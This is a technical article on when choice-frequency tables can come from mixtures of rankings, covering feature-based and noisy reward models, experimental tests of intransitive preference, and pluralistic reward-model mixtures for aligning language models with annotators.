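| Options | One feature | Two features | Three features | n − 1 features |
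|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 24 | 24 |
| 5 | 2 | 20 | 72 | 120 |
| 10 | 2 | 90 | 1,742 | 3,628,800 |
| 20 | 2 | 380 | 33,632 | about 2.4 quintillion |

With n − 1 features in general position, we can choose weights to produce any reward gaps, so every ranking is possible. If the number of features is small and fixed, the list of possible rankings is short enough for an ordinary linear program, so testing whether a mixture can reproduce a pattern is no longer hard.

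Cover also gives an example that shows which tables disappear. Suppose there are two features, and option m lies inside the triangle formed by a, b and c. The reward of m is then a weighted average of the other three rewards, so at least one of them is higher. Nobody can prefer m to all three, which means that

$$p_{ma} + p_{mb} + p_{mc} \le 2.$$

If m is a compromise that 70% of people prefer to each of the other three options, these three proportions sum to 2.1, and no mixture of linear rewards can reproduce the table. If the rewards didn't have to be linear, a mixture could reproduce it by having 70% of people rank m first and 30% rank it last.

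If the four points form a convex quadrilateral instead, any of them can come first. Two opposite corners can't both beat the other two, because the diagonals cross and the reward at the crossing point is a weighted average of the rewards at the ends of either diagonal. There are still 12 possible rankings, but they are a different set from those in the previous case.

Adding noise doesn't solve the problem. In *Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models*, Chang, Narita and Saito (2022) studied mixtures of noisy linear rewards, which economists use to predict demand. They proved that these mixtures can come arbitrarily close to every mixture of rankings, for choices from pairs and larger menus, exactly when the options' features are *affinely independent*, meaning that no option's features are a weighted sum of the others' with weights that add up to 1. For n options, this requires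 at least n − 1 features, and n − 1 are usually enough. Squares and products count as features, so two original features can become five, which is usually enough for six options.

Using DVD sales data with four products and two features, Chang and colleagues found that linear models approximate half of all rankings badly. In their example of how this could mislead a retailer, half of the customers rank product 3 first, a quarter rank product 1 first and product 3 second, and a quarter want product 2 and would otherwise buy nothing. The retailer earns most from product 3 and has to drop product 1 or product 2. Dropping product 1 is better, because its buyers would switch to product 3. But a linear model can't predict much switching between those two products, and it may predict that the buyers of product 2 would buy another product instead. The retailer might therefore drop product 2 and lose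 a quarter of the customers.

### Ideal points

An *ideal-point* reward is higher the closer an option lies to a person's favourite position. In the plane, two options tie for anyone whose favourite position is on their perpendicular bisector, and these bisectors divide the plane into regions with one ranking each. Carbonero, Castellano and colleagues (2021), in *Permutations of point sets in $\mathbb{R}^d$*, credit Good and Tideman (1977) with finding the maximum number of regions, which is 18 for four options and 916 for ten.

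If the options lie on a line, a person prefers the left option of a pair when their ideal point is left of the pair's midpoint. At most n(n−1)/2 + 1 rankings are then possible, or 46 for ten options. The test is simple when we know the options' positions. The share preferring the left option is the share of ideal points left of the midpoint, so it must never fall as the midpoint moves right. If a, b, c and d are equally spaced in that order, the pairs a, d and b, c have the same midpoint. The share preferring a to d must therefore equal the share preferring b to c, and no mixture of these rankings can reproduce a table in which the two shares differ.

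*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses ideal points to model annotators who disagree about the outputs of AI models. Each annotator's ideal point is a weighted average of K shared prototype points. In a second version, each annotator's reward function is a weighted average of K prototype reward functions. Apart from noise, if all the prototypes rank one response above another, so does every annotator. With two prototypes, each pair of responses changes order at most once as the weight moves from one prototype to the other, so a prompt with n responses has at most n(n−1)/2 + 1 possible rankings.

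### Single-peaked rankings

Sometimes we know the order of the options along an axis, such as candidates from left to right, but not the distances between them. A ranking is *single-peaked* if, on each side of its top option, options closer to that option rank higher. Equivalently, for any three options, the one in the middle on the axis is never ranked last of the three. There are 2^(n−1) such rankings of n options, because the last place must go to one of the two ends of the axis, the next-to-last place to one of the two ends of what remains, and so on up to second place.

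The exact test needs only one condition, which Smeulders and colleagues proved to be both necessary and sufficient. Smeulders (2018), in *Testing a Mixture Model of Single-Peaked Preferences*, credits Dridi with the same result in 1994. For every three options in the order i, j, k along the axis,

$$p_{ij} \le p_{ik} \le p_{jk}.$$

The share preferring the left option of a pair can't fall when either option moves right. To see why this condition is necessary, take options i, j and k in order from left to right. Anyone who prefers i to j has a favourite to the left of j, and so also prefers i to k. Anyone who prefers i to k must also prefer j to k, since otherwise j would come last of the three.

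To show that the condition is sufficient, we draw one number t at random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. For each pair with i before j on the axis, we place i above j if p_ij is greater than t, and below j otherwise. This happens with probability p_ij, so all the shares match. We only have to check that the result is always a single-peaked ranking. For three options, t can fall in four places:

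| Position of t | Result |
|---|---|
| Below p_ij | i, j, k |
| Between p_ij and p_ik | j, i, k |
| Between p_ik and p_jk | j, k, i |
| Above p_jk | k, j, i |

None of these is a cycle, and j never comes last. Pairwise preferences with no cycle of three options have no cycles of any length, so the preferences on all n options form a single-peaked ranking.

For example, suppose 30% prefer a low budget to a medium one, 50% prefer low to high, and 80% prefer medium to high. The threshold gives four rankings, listed from most to least preferred: low, medium, high (30%); medium, low, high (20%); medium, high, low (30%); and high, medium, low (20%).

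The ranking changes only when t passes one of the shares, so the mixture has at most n(n−1)/2 + 1 components. This is the same as the general limit, but here we can write the mixture down directly instead of searching for it.

Far fewer rankings are enough when the shares are coarse or the match can be approximate. If every share is a multiple of 10%, ten equally weighted rankings match the table exactly, however many options there are. Rounding every share to the nearest 10% also preserves the condition, so ten rankings can match any single-peaked table to within 5 percentage points on every pair. For unrestricted tables on 100 options, the random draws described earlier needed about 1,840 rankings to guarantee the same accuracy.

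If we don't know the axis, Smeulders gives an algorithm that finds one whenever one exists. The number of steps grows only with the square of the number of options. The price of this convenience is that very few tables pass. Smeulders estimated the percentages by drawing tables at random:

| Options | Any rankings | Single-peaked on some axis | Single-peaked on a given axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66.7% | 50.0% | 16.7% |
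| 4 | 25.2% | 3.4% | 0.28% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.02% | 0.0007% |

Tables with majority cycles are among those a mixture can no longer reproduce when its rankings must be single-peaked. If majorities prefer a to b and b to c, no majority can prefer c to a, whichever axis is used, so no single-peaked population could make Jane's choices.

A table can satisfy the condition even when people's rankings aren't single-peaked. In Smeulders's example, 40% of the population hold acb, 40% hold bca and 20% hold bac. These rankings aren't all single-peaked on the axis a, b, c, because 40% of people rank b last. Yet the table satisfies the condition for that axis, since 40% prefer a to b, 60% prefer a to c and 60% prefer b to c. The threshold method reproduces these shares with 40% abc, 20% bac and 40% cba, a mixture in which nobody ranks b last.

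Different single-peaked populations can produce the same table, as with rankings in general. The threshold gives one of these populations, in which people can be lined up so that, for every pair, those who prefer the left option come first. *Single-Crossing Random Utility Models* (Apesteguia, Ballester and Lu, 2017) proves that when a population can be lined up this way, its choices determine its rankings and their weights uniquely.

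### Noisy rewards

All the reward functions above, apart from those with added noise, choose the higher reward every time. The *Bradley–Terry model* makes the choice random:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}},$$

where r_i is the reward of option i. Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

The odds of choosing i over j, p_ij/p_ji, are e^(r_i − r_j). Around a circle of three options the rewards cancel, so the odds multiply to 1. This gives a product rule:

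$$p_{ij}\,p_{jk}\,p_{ki} = p_{ji}\,p_{kj}\,p_{ik}.$$

Two of the shares therefore determine the third. If a beats b 90% of the time and b beats c 90% of the time, the odds of a over c are 9 × 9 = 81 to 1, so a beats c 98.8% of the time. A single Bradley–Terry reward can't produce Jane's table, because it would make the odds around the cycle multiply to 1, and in her table they multiply to 8.

A Bradley–Terry reward is itself a mixture of rankings. We add independent noise from a *Gumbel distribution* to each option's reward and rank the options by their totals. A Gumbel variable is minus the logarithm of an exponential waiting time, so this is the same as giving each option i a random waiting time with rate e^(r_i) and ranking the shortest wait first. The probability that i ranks above j is i's share of their combined rate, e^(r_i) / (e^(r_i) + e^(r_j)), which is the Bradley–Terry formula.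 *Joint Location and Cost Planning in Maximum Capture Facility Location* (2022) describes how the same noise produces the multinomial logit model for choices from larger menus.

The clocks also give the weight of every ranking. Zhao, Liu and Xia (2020), in *Learning Mixtures of Random Utility Models with Features from Incomplete Preferences*, state the formula, known as the *Plackett–Luce model*:

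$$w_{abc\ldots} = \frac{e^{r_a}}{e^{r_a}+e^{r_b}+e^{r_c}+\cdots} \times \frac{e^{r_b}}{e^{r_b}+e^{r_c}+\cdots} \times \cdots$$

If the rates of a, b and c are 1, 2 and 4, the ranking cba has a weight of 4/7 × 2/3, or 38%, and even abc has nearly 5%. An annotator who draws new noise for every comparison could give cyclic answers, but the pairwise table would be the same.

Each Bradley–Terry reward is equivalent to a mixture of rankings, so the table for any mixture of these rewards must lie in the linear ordering polytope. It can't lie on the boundary, because a table on a flat side can come only from rankings on that side, and Bradley–Terry rewards give positive weight to every ranking. Jane's table is on the boundary, so no finite mixture of Bradley–Terry rewards can match it exactly, although a mixture of three can come close. If the first, second and third options in each of her rankings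 have rewards of 10, 5 and 0, every step of the cycle gets 66.2% instead of 66.7%.

Finite mixtures of Bradley–Terry reward functions can reproduce every table in the interior of the polytope. Multiplying a function's rewards by a large number moves its table close to a corner. If we do this with one function for each of the n! rankings, mixtures of these functions reproduce every table except those in a thin layer near the boundary. Any given interior table lies outside that layer if the multiplier is large enough. By Carathéodory's theorem, reproducing it then takes at most n(n−1)/2 + 1 of the functions.

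Far fewer reward functions may be enough, because each can have gaps of different sizes. Suppose a third of people almost always choose according to the ranking abc, and two-thirds follow a Bradley–Terry reward with rates of 1, 2 and 4 for a, b and c. Overall, about 55.6% choose a over b, 55.6% choose b over c, and 53.3% choose c over a. Two Bradley–Terry rewards can thus produce a majority cycle, which is impossible with two rankings because every majority would agree with the ranking that has more weight.

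Counting parameters gives a lower bound. A mixture of K Bradley–Terry rewards has K(n−1) free reward gaps and K − 1 free weights, or Kn − 1 numbers in total. To reproduce tables that fill any volume, it needs at least as many numbers as there are pairs:

$$Kn - 1 \ge \frac{n(n-1)}{2}.$$

K must therefore be at least half the number of options. Almost every table on 100 options needs at least 50 Bradley–Terry rewards, and 4,951 are enough for any table in the interior. The count doesn't show where between these limits the true number lies. *Representing Random Utility Choice Models with Neural Networks* (2022) quotes McFadden and Train on a similar gap in their theorem on mixtures of logit models. The theorem shows that these mixtures can approximate any random utility model, but not "how many terms are needed to obtain acceptable approximations".

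### Voters who leave some options unranked

Totschnig and colleagues loosen the rules instead, with the partly undecided voters described earlier. A voter's *width* is the size of the largest group of options that the voter leaves unranked against each other. When voters have no preference between two options, they may choose either. A population therefore matches a table if, for every pair,

$$\text{share who rank } i \text{ above } j \;\le\; p_{ij} \;\le\; 1 - \text{share who rank } j \text{ above } i.$$

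The *rationality number* of a table is the smallest *k* for which a mixture of voters, each of width at most *k*, reproduces the table. A rationality number of 1 means that a mixture of full rankings reproduces the table.

The six-option fence table has a rationality number of 2. Half of the voters share one ranking of the three u's and one ranking of the three v's, and the other half reverse both, so pairs within each group split evenly. Nobody ranks a u against a v, so the voters can choose between them as the table requires.

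The same method works whenever every share is 0, 1/2 or 1. We colour the options so that no two with a unanimous preference between them have the same colour, and the voters rank only options of the same colour. The rationality number is therefore at most the number of colours needed. It can be much smaller, since a table in which everyone holds the same ranking needs n colours but has a rationality number of 1. Totschnig and colleagues also proved that for every number of colours k, some table has a rationality number of at least k/5.

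If every share is 0 or 1, one voter is always enough. The rationality number is then the smallest number of groups into which we can divide the options so that no group contains a cycle. For n options, it is at most 3n/log₂ n, and for some tables it is at least n/(2 log₂ n + 1). With 1,000 options, the upper limit is about 300, and for some tables the number is at least 48. The upper limit applies to every other table too, because any table is an average of tables whose shares are all 0 or 1.

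Finding the rationality number is NP-complete, and so is just deciding whether it is at most 2. For tables whose shares are all 0 or 1 and whose rationality number is 2, Totschnig and colleagues cite a polynomial-time algorithm by Klingelhoefer and Newman that divides the options into ten groups without cycles. This gives a matching voter with a width of at most 10.

The rationality number is a coarse measure of how far a table is from being reproducible. A cycle of 70% majorities would be reproducible if each majority were only about 3.3 percentage points smaller, but its rationality number is 2, the same as that of the unanimous cycle.

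## Do people's choices satisfy the conditions?

Most people's repeated choices between gambles fit a mixture of rankings, even in experiments designed to produce cycles. But small experiments can miss moderate violations, and a table of choice frequencies can fit a mixture even when the choices didn't come from rankings.

### Tversky's gambles

The claim that people have intransitive preferences rests largely on an experiment that the psychologist Amos Tversky published in 1969. Each of his five gambles offered a chance to win a prize, and otherwise paid nothing:

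| | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 7/24 | 8/24 | 9/24 | 10/24 | 11/24 |
| Prize | $5.00 | $4.75 | $4.50 | $4.25 | $4.00 |

Participants saw each chance of winning as the shaded part of a wheel, without numbers, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. Tversky expected some people to choose the larger prize when the chances looked alike, and the better chance when the chances clearly differed. Someone who follows this rule, called a *lexicographic semiorder*, could prefer a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e, but e to a.

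Tversky kept the eight of 18 volunteers who had seemed most prone to cycles in a pilot session. They compared each of the ten pairs 20 times, with other gambles in between to make earlier answers harder to remember. Several violated weak stochastic transitivity, and Tversky concluded that people could be intransitive.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because someone whose rankings vary, like Jane, can violate weak stochastic transitivity without ever holding a cyclic preference. Tversky's statistics were also wrong. In 1985, Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne showed that only one of his violations was statistically significant. Regenwetter and colleagues found more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper over 20 years, but fewer than 25 of Iverson and Falmagne's correction.

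### One triangle with 20 choices per pair

Jane's true shares add up to exactly 2, the most that the triangle inequality allows. If Jim recorded 20 independent choices for each pair, the observed shares would add up to more than 2 about 45% of the time. We therefore need to know whether sampling error could have put a table outside the polytope before we reject a mixture of rankings.

Suppose someone chooses a over b, b over c, and c over a 15 times out of 20 each. The shares add up to 2.25. A test of whether a mixture of rankings could have produced them has three steps:

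1. Find the reproducible table that makes the data most likely. Here it gives each step of the cycle a share of 2/3.
2. Measure how much better the observed shares explain the data than that table does. The usual measure, G², is twice the logarithm of the ratio of the two likelihoods.
3. Calculate how often sampling error would produce a G² at least this large if the table from step 1 were the true one.

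In this example,

$$G^2 = 2 \times 3 \times \left[15 \ln\frac{0.75}{0.667} + 5 \ln\frac{0.25}{0.333}\right] \approx 1.97.$$

If the true table is on a flat side of the polytope, the probability of a G² at least this large is 8%, half of what an ordinary test would give. An ordinary test would compare G² with a *chi-square distribution* with one degree of freedom, which describes the square of a normally distributed error, and the result would be 16%. That test treats errors in both directions as evidence against the hypothesis. Here only errors that push the table out of the polytope count, and about half of all samples fall inside it and have a G² of 0.

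A Bayesian test instead computes the probability that the true table is reproducible. We can start by treating every table in the cube as equally likely, which makes the probability 67%. We then weight each table by how likely it makes the data, and the new probability is the share of the weight inside the polytope.

| Choices for each step, out of 20 | Sum of the shares | Probability of a G² this large by chance | Bayesian probability that the true table is reproducible |
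|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1.95 | Already inside the polytope | 69% |
| 14 | 2.10 | 29% | 38% |
| 15 | 2.25 | 8% | 13% |
| 16 | 2.40 | 1% | 2% |

At the usual 5% threshold, the test rejects a mixture of rankings only in the last row. The fit in the first row is perfect, but the Bayesian probability has barely risen from 67%. With so few choices, observed frequencies just inside the polytope could easily have come from underlying probabilities just outside it.

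### Where several flat sides meet

With five options, the best-fitting table often lies on an edge or at a corner, where several flat sides meet. If two sides meet at a right angle, about a quarter of the samples from a table on that edge fall inside the polytope, half violate one of the two conditions, and a quarter violate both. The distribution of G² is then a weighted average of chi-square distributions with zero, one and two degrees of freedom, with weights that depend on the angle.

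In 2009, Clintin Davis-Stober published a method for calculating these weights from the shape of the polytope around the best-fitting table. The method needs the polytope's inequalities, so Regenwetter and colleagues describe it as a solution for up to seven options.

Their analysis of Tversky's data shows why simply counting violations is misleading. One participant violated six of the 20 triangle inequalities, but by such small amounts that sampling error would produce a G² at least that large 34% of the time. For another participant, who violated only one, the figure was 20%.

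Counting cycles in the answers is no better a test of the conditions. In Regenwetter and colleagues' own experiment, the two sets of choices that significantly violated the conditions contained 29 and 46 cycles of three, but twelve sets that passed the test contained more than 29. In a commentary, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) criticize the brain-imaging study *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences* for using a descriptive index to decide which participants were intransitive.

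### What the experiments found

Mixtures of rankings can reproduce two-thirds of all possible tables for three options but only about 5% for five, so passing the test with five options is much stronger evidence for a mixture.

Regenwetter and colleagues recruited 18 students without screening them for cycles. Each student chose between pairs of gambles from three sets of five, seeing each pair 20 times with other gambles in between. One set used Tversky's prizes adjusted to 2007 dollars, which ranged from $22.40 to $28.00. In another, every gamble had the same average payout of $8.80, which was meant to make the choices harder. The third offered prizes such as coffees, paperbacks and movie rentals. At the end, each student played one of their chosen gambles for real.

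| Gambles | People | Tables outside the polytope | Significant violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky's original data | 8, selected from 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Tversky's gambles, updated | 18 | 4 | 1 |
| Equal average payouts | 18 | 8 | 1 |
| Non-cash prizes | 18 | 6 | 0 |

The same student produced both significant violations in the new experiment. With a 5% threshold, up to 2.7 false alarms are expected in 54 tests, so two violations are no evidence against mixtures of rankings. In Tversky's data, a second participant was right at the threshold, and *Rationality or Irrationality of Preferences?* (Guo, 2018) counts that case as a violation too.

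Guo also reports a larger experiment from 2012, in which mixtures of rankings fit the choices of 64 of 67 people in the first session and all 54 who returned for the second. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* applied the same test to people with damage to a part of the brain involved in decision making, who chose 15 times between each pair of five items. Their choices varied but still fit transitive preferences.

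But when Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed a 2001 study of birds, they found significant violations in four of the 12.

The Bayesian results are also more mixed. Guo used *Bayes factors*, which compare how well the mixture model and an unrestricted model predict the data. They favoured mixtures of rankings for 62 of the 67 people in the first session of the 2012 experiment and 51 of the 54 in the second, but for only 12 of the 18 students with each set of cash gambles and two of Tversky's eight participants. A Bayesian analysis by McCausland, Davis-Stober and Marley found strong evidence that a large majority of participants, but not all, satisfy random utility.

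### Letting people say they are indifferent

All of these tests required people to choose one of two options, even if they had no preference. This does no harm if people with no preference toss a fair coin, but they may choose in some other way. Someone who doesn't care about a, b or c could still always pick a over b, b over c, and c over a. Their choices would form a unanimous cycle even though they have no cyclic preference.

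Violating the conditions doesn't prove that someone's preferences are intransitive, because transitive preferences don't have to be strict rankings. Five options have 120 strict rankings, but 154,303 transitive preference relations if people can be indifferent or leave options unranked.

*Behavioral variability of choices versus structural inconsistency of preferences* (Regenwetter and Davis-Stober, 2012) therefore tested mixtures of *weak orders*, rankings that allow ties. For each pair of gambles, participants could choose either one or say they were indifferent. The experiment used three sets of five gambles and repeated each pair 45 times per person, according to the data description *regenwetter2012* on RDocumentation.

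Each pair now has two independent shares, one for each gamble, and the remaining answers are "indifferent", so the polytope has 20 dimensions instead of 10. Davis-Stober and colleagues note that it has 541 corners, one for each weak order, and 75,834 flat sides. The polytope for strict rankings of five options has 40 flat sides.

Regenwetter and Davis-Stober concluded that people's choices fit this model. They recommended that researchers stop developing new intransitive theories and try to explain why preferences look like weak orders.

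### Are repeated choices independent?

The tests treat a person's choices as independent draws with fixed probabilities. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, found evidence against this in Regenwetter and colleagues' data. He compared each student's 20 rounds of choices with one another. For 15 of the 18 students, rounds farther apart tended to be less alike. If nothing had changed over time, the chance of seeing this in so many students would be 0.4%.

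People may change their minds as they gain experience with the gambles. Birnbaum describes an earlier experiment in which a few people followed one ranking perfectly for at least two rounds and later followed the reverse ranking just as perfectly.

A gradual change of this kind leaves the true shares inside the polytope, because an average of mixtures is another mixture. Regenwetter, Dana, Davis-Stober and Guo made this point in a reply to Birnbaum, reprinted in Guo's thesis.

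Dependence between answers can increase or decrease the sampling error. If Jim asked Jane about all three pairs each evening, each evening's answers would fit one ranking, so her table would never fall outside the polytope, instead of 45% of the time. But if she tended to repeat her earlier answer to each question, 20 answers would contain less information than 20 independent ones, and false alarms could become more common.

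When researchers pool choices from many people, independence fails simply because people have different tastes. Birnbaum reanalysed data from 327 people who each saw the same pairs of gambles twice. On one pair, 71 people changed their answer, whereas about 146 would have done so if the two answers had been independent.

Birnbaum prefers a *true-and-error model*, which assumes that each person has fixed preferences within a block of questions but sometimes answers wrongly. Asking the same question twice in a block reveals the error rate, because someone who makes errors with probability e gives two different answers with probability 2e(1 − e). If people change their answer 18% of the time, the error rate is 10%. Birnbaum and Bahra (2012), in *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency*, apply the model to individuals, whose true preferences can change from one block to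 the next.

The dispute is mostly about method. Birnbaum agrees that the evidence for intransitive preferences is weak and reports an estimate from the true-and-error model that only 1% of people were truly intransitive on one set of three gambles.

### Cycles that look like rankings

Birnbaum also points out that a person who never has a consistent ranking can pass the test. Suppose someone prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a in 66 of 100 rounds, and has the reverse cycle in the other 34. Each preference in the first cycle then has a share of 0.66. The three shares add up to 1.98, which is below the limit of 2, so the triangle inequality holds and a mixture of rankings can reproduce the table.

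Jane would produce nearly the same table. To tell her apart from someone whose preferences are always cyclic, we would have to look at which answers occur together in each round.

Regenwetter, Dana, Davis-Stober and Guo replied that this requires far too much data with five options. The ten pairs can produce 1,024 patterns of answers, so an average of 25 observations per pattern would require 256,000 choices. Estimating the ten shares with 25 observations each requires only 250 choices. Three options would require less data, but the test would be weak because six of the eight possible patterns are rankings.

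Analysing patterns also requires knowing when a person's preferences change. Suppose someone has cyclic preferences: a over b, b over c, and c over a. They choose a over b and b over c, but their preferences switch to the reverse cycle just before the third question, so they choose a over c. The answers match the ranking abc, although the person never held it.

The reply also tested Tversky's explanation, the lexicographic semiorder rule. For his gambles, the rule can produce 111 sets of preferences, depending on whether a person looks first at prizes or chances and on how large a difference must be to matter, and 104 of these are intransitive. Mixtures of the 104 intransitive ones failed to fit the choices of 15 of the 18 students with each set of cash gambles. Mixtures of all 111 failed for only nine students with Tversky's updated gambles and seven with the equal-payout gambles.

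Many students' choices therefore fit both a mixture of rankings and a mixture of lexicographic semiorders, so a good fit to the first doesn't rule out the second. Guo's Bayes factors favoured one version of the semiorder model for all eight of Tversky's original participants. Tversky's explanation may still be right for some of them, although he had selected them for their tendency to form cycles.

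### What 20 choices per pair can miss

Regenwetter and colleagues checked their test on 1,000 random tables outside the polytope. With 20 simulated choices per pair, the test correctly rejected a mixture of rankings 76.6% of the time. But random tables often lie far outside the polytope, and violations closer to the boundary are much harder to detect.

If three options form a cycle in which each is chosen over the next with probability 75%, a test with 20 choices per pair would detect the violation a little less than half the time. If the probability were 70%, the test would need about 400 choices per pair to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

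In a test of this size, a large observed violation can fail to reach significance. With Tversky's updated gambles, one student in the experiment chose a over b 90% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80%, and d over a 80%. These shares add up to 3.35, but a mixture of rankings can reach at most 3 for a cycle of four. The student took the larger prize when the chances of winning were similar and the better chance when they were far apart, as Tversky had predicted. Yet the full test gave a probability of 9%, so the violation was not significant.

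Birnbaum found that the student gave this exact cycle of answers in 12 of the 20 rounds. A mixture of rankings with independent choices would give the cycle a probability of at most 31.6% in each round. But he picked out these four gambles after seeing the data, and concluded that the result "may or may not be real".

Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, reviewed six replications of Tversky's task and found that many individuals violated weak stochastic transitivity in predictable ways. A mixture of rankings can produce such violations. But if many people show the cycle Tversky predicted, his rule explains why it is common, and a general mixture model does not.

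### Tests from 2026

Economists often have only pooled data, with a few choices from each person. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) examines what violations of strong stochastic transitivity mean in such data. Differences between people can produce these violations, as with the children choosing between bicycles and a pony, though some researchers take such violations as a sign that certain options are hard to compare.

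In one experiment that Si reanalyses, 84% of choices favoured KitKat over M&M's, 58% favoured M&M's over fruit snacks, and 61% favoured KitKat over fruit snacks. Strong stochastic transitivity would require the last share to be at least 84%. But four groups with fixed rankings can match all three shares:

| Ranking | Share of people |
|---|---|
| KitKat, M&M's, fruit snacks | 58% |
| Fruit snacks, KitKat, M&M's | 23% |
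| Fruit snacks, M&M's, KitKat | 16% |
| KitKat, fruit snacks, M&M's | 3% |

Si's test allows each person's choices to be random, but requires them to depend only on the options' positions on that person's scale of value. For up to five options, this permits exactly the same tables as a mixture of rankings, because anyone with a fixed ranking meets the requirement, and anyone who meets it has choice probabilities that satisfy the triangle inequalities.

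Many researchers allow for sampling error with the *bootstrap*, which repeatedly resamples the data. The bootstrap can fail at the edges and corners of a polytope, so Si uses a method that controls the rate of false alarms wherever the true table lies.

Si applied the test to the snack data and to an experiment on which images look alike. In both cases, differences between people explained the data better than differences in how hard the options were to compare. The first explanation fit more of the real data and ruled out more random tables. Violations of strong stochastic transitivity in pooled data are therefore weak evidence that some comparisons are harder than others.

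Song and colleagues avoided sampling error in their tests of language models by reading the models' choice probabilities directly. Many of the 20 models substantially violated transitivity when choosing between gambles from Tversky's experiments and a later study.

Whether a model passes the triangle test can depend on its *temperature*, a setting that makes its choices more or less random. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model chooses a over b, b over c, and c over a, each with probability 60%. A mixture of rankings can reproduce these probabilities. At a temperature of 0.2, the lowest in the study, the same underlying scores would give probabilities of about 88%, which no mixture can reproduce.

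## Can a small set of reward models match annotator fractions?

A few reward models can come closer to annotators' fractions than any single model that picks one response in each pair. But predicting an even split on every pair can also beat such a model, so this is limited evidence that a mixture of rankings fits. Most datasets also compare too few responses per prompt to test whether one does.

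### One reward model and majority cycles

Developers often train language models on human comparisons, in which annotators see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. The developers then train a *reward model*, usually a neural network, to give each response a number, typically by fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to the annotators' choices. They then adjust the language model to produce responses with high rewards while keeping it close to the original.

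In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) ask when one reward model can give the higher reward to the response most annotators prefer in every pair. If no pair is tied, this is possible exactly when the majority preferences form no Condorcet cycle, because a single ranking can agree with all of them only in that case.

Liu and colleagues also prove that the probability of having no cycle shrinks exponentially as the number of responses grows. They assume at least three annotators, each with a strict ranking of all the responses. The annotators draw their rankings independently, either with every ranking equally likely or from a Plackett–Luce model whose rates all stay between two fixed positive limits.

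The case of three annotators and equally likely rankings shows why. Three responses form a cycle only if the annotators hold abc, bca and cab, or the reverses of these rankings. This happens in 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or one in 18. If we divide 300 responses into 100 separate groups of three, the orders within different groups are independent, so the probability that no group contains a cycle is (17/18)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.3%.

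The assumptions are less realistic for long lists. The limits on the rates don't let the gap between good and bad responses keep widening as the list grows, and a single cycle counts even if it involves only responses nobody would want.

A mixture can reproduce cycles of this kind, because giving the annotators' own rankings equal weight yields the table. With three annotators, three reward functions are enough.

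Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, built a mixture of five reward models. Each model learned one attribute from HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rate responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. With equal weights on the five models, majority preferences among 20 responses formed a cycle on 57% of prompts. The voters are models of attributes, so the figure doesn't measure how often human majorities form cycles.

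Even without a cycle, ordinary training may not find the reward function that agrees with the majorities. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that if annotators compare all pairs equally often and the rewards can take any values, the Bradley–Terry fit orders responses by *Borda score*. A response's Borda score is the share of annotators who prefer it to another response, averaged over all the other responses. Suppose 55% of annotators rank three responses abc, from best to worst, and 45% rank them bca. A majority prefers a to both b and c, but a's Borda score is 55% and b's is 72.5%, so the reward model puts b first.

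If annotators compare only some of the pairs, the result also depends on which pairs they compare. Pásztor and colleagues illustrate this with a cycle like Jane's. The reward model ranks *a* first if nobody compares *a* with *c*, *b* first if nobody compares *a* with *b*, and *c* first if nobody compares *b* with *c*.

### Matching fractions instead of majorities

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* aims to match the size of each majority as well as its direction. For two responses y and y′ to a prompt, p is the fraction of all annotators who prefer y, and p̂ is the total weight of the reward functions that score y higher. As before, a mixture is ε-pairwise calibrated if the average of (p̂ − p)² over random prompts and pairs is at most ε.

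Only the order of the rewards matters. A language model trained on one of these reward functions would normally still produce some lower-reward responses, so the models' outputs may not match the annotator fractions even if the rewards are calibrated.

The definition doesn't require knowing who cast each vote. The method in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) does, because it fits a few shared reward functions and a separate set of weights for each annotator. That information can be valuable. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per annotator can't distinguish a population indifferent between two responses from one split into strongly opposed camps. Under certain conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the whole mix of types.

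### Adding one reward model at a time

Since finding an exact match is NP-hard in the worst case, *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards* uses a heuristic called *forward stagewise additive modelling*. Write s for the Bradley–Terry probability that a reward model gives to y over y′. The method works as follows:

1. Train the first reward model to bring s as close as possible to the annotators' fraction p, measured by squared error.
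2. For each pair, calculate the residual e = p − p̂, which is how far the current mixture falls short.
3. Train another reward model to minimize (e − s)².
4. Add it to the mixture, choose all the weights again to minimize the error on the training data, and return to step 2.

The third step looks odd, because a residual can be negative and a probability can't. It makes more sense once we consider that a dataset can list the two responses in either order. Swapping them changes e to −e and s to 1 − s, and the two squared errors add up to

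$$(e-s)^2 + \big(-e-(1-s)\big)^2 = 2\left(s - \tfrac12 - e\right)^2 + \tfrac12.$$

If both orders are equally common, the new model's target is s = 1/2 + e. Suppose 75% of annotators prefer y to y′ and the first model also ranks y higher. The residual e is −25%, so the second model's target is 25% and it learns to rank y′ higher. Weighting the two models 3/4 and 1/4 then matches the annotator fraction exactly.

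When the first model ranks a unanimous pair correctly, the residual is zero and the second model's target is 50%. But the mixture counts the second model's vote in full even when that model's two rewards are almost equal. A later model can therefore introduce errors on pairs that earlier models ranked correctly, and only the choice of weights limits these errors.

### The experiment

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards* tested the method on four datasets. For each, it trained eight reward models, starting from versions of Llama-3-8B, a small open language model from 2024.

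The experiment compared these mixtures with the single deterministic reward model that has the lowest possible average squared error, which would side with the majority on every pair. If a fraction p of annotators is in the majority on a pair, this model's squared error on that pair is (1 − p)². Mixtures of two to four models often had lower error on held-out prompts, and the gains tapered off at around six models.

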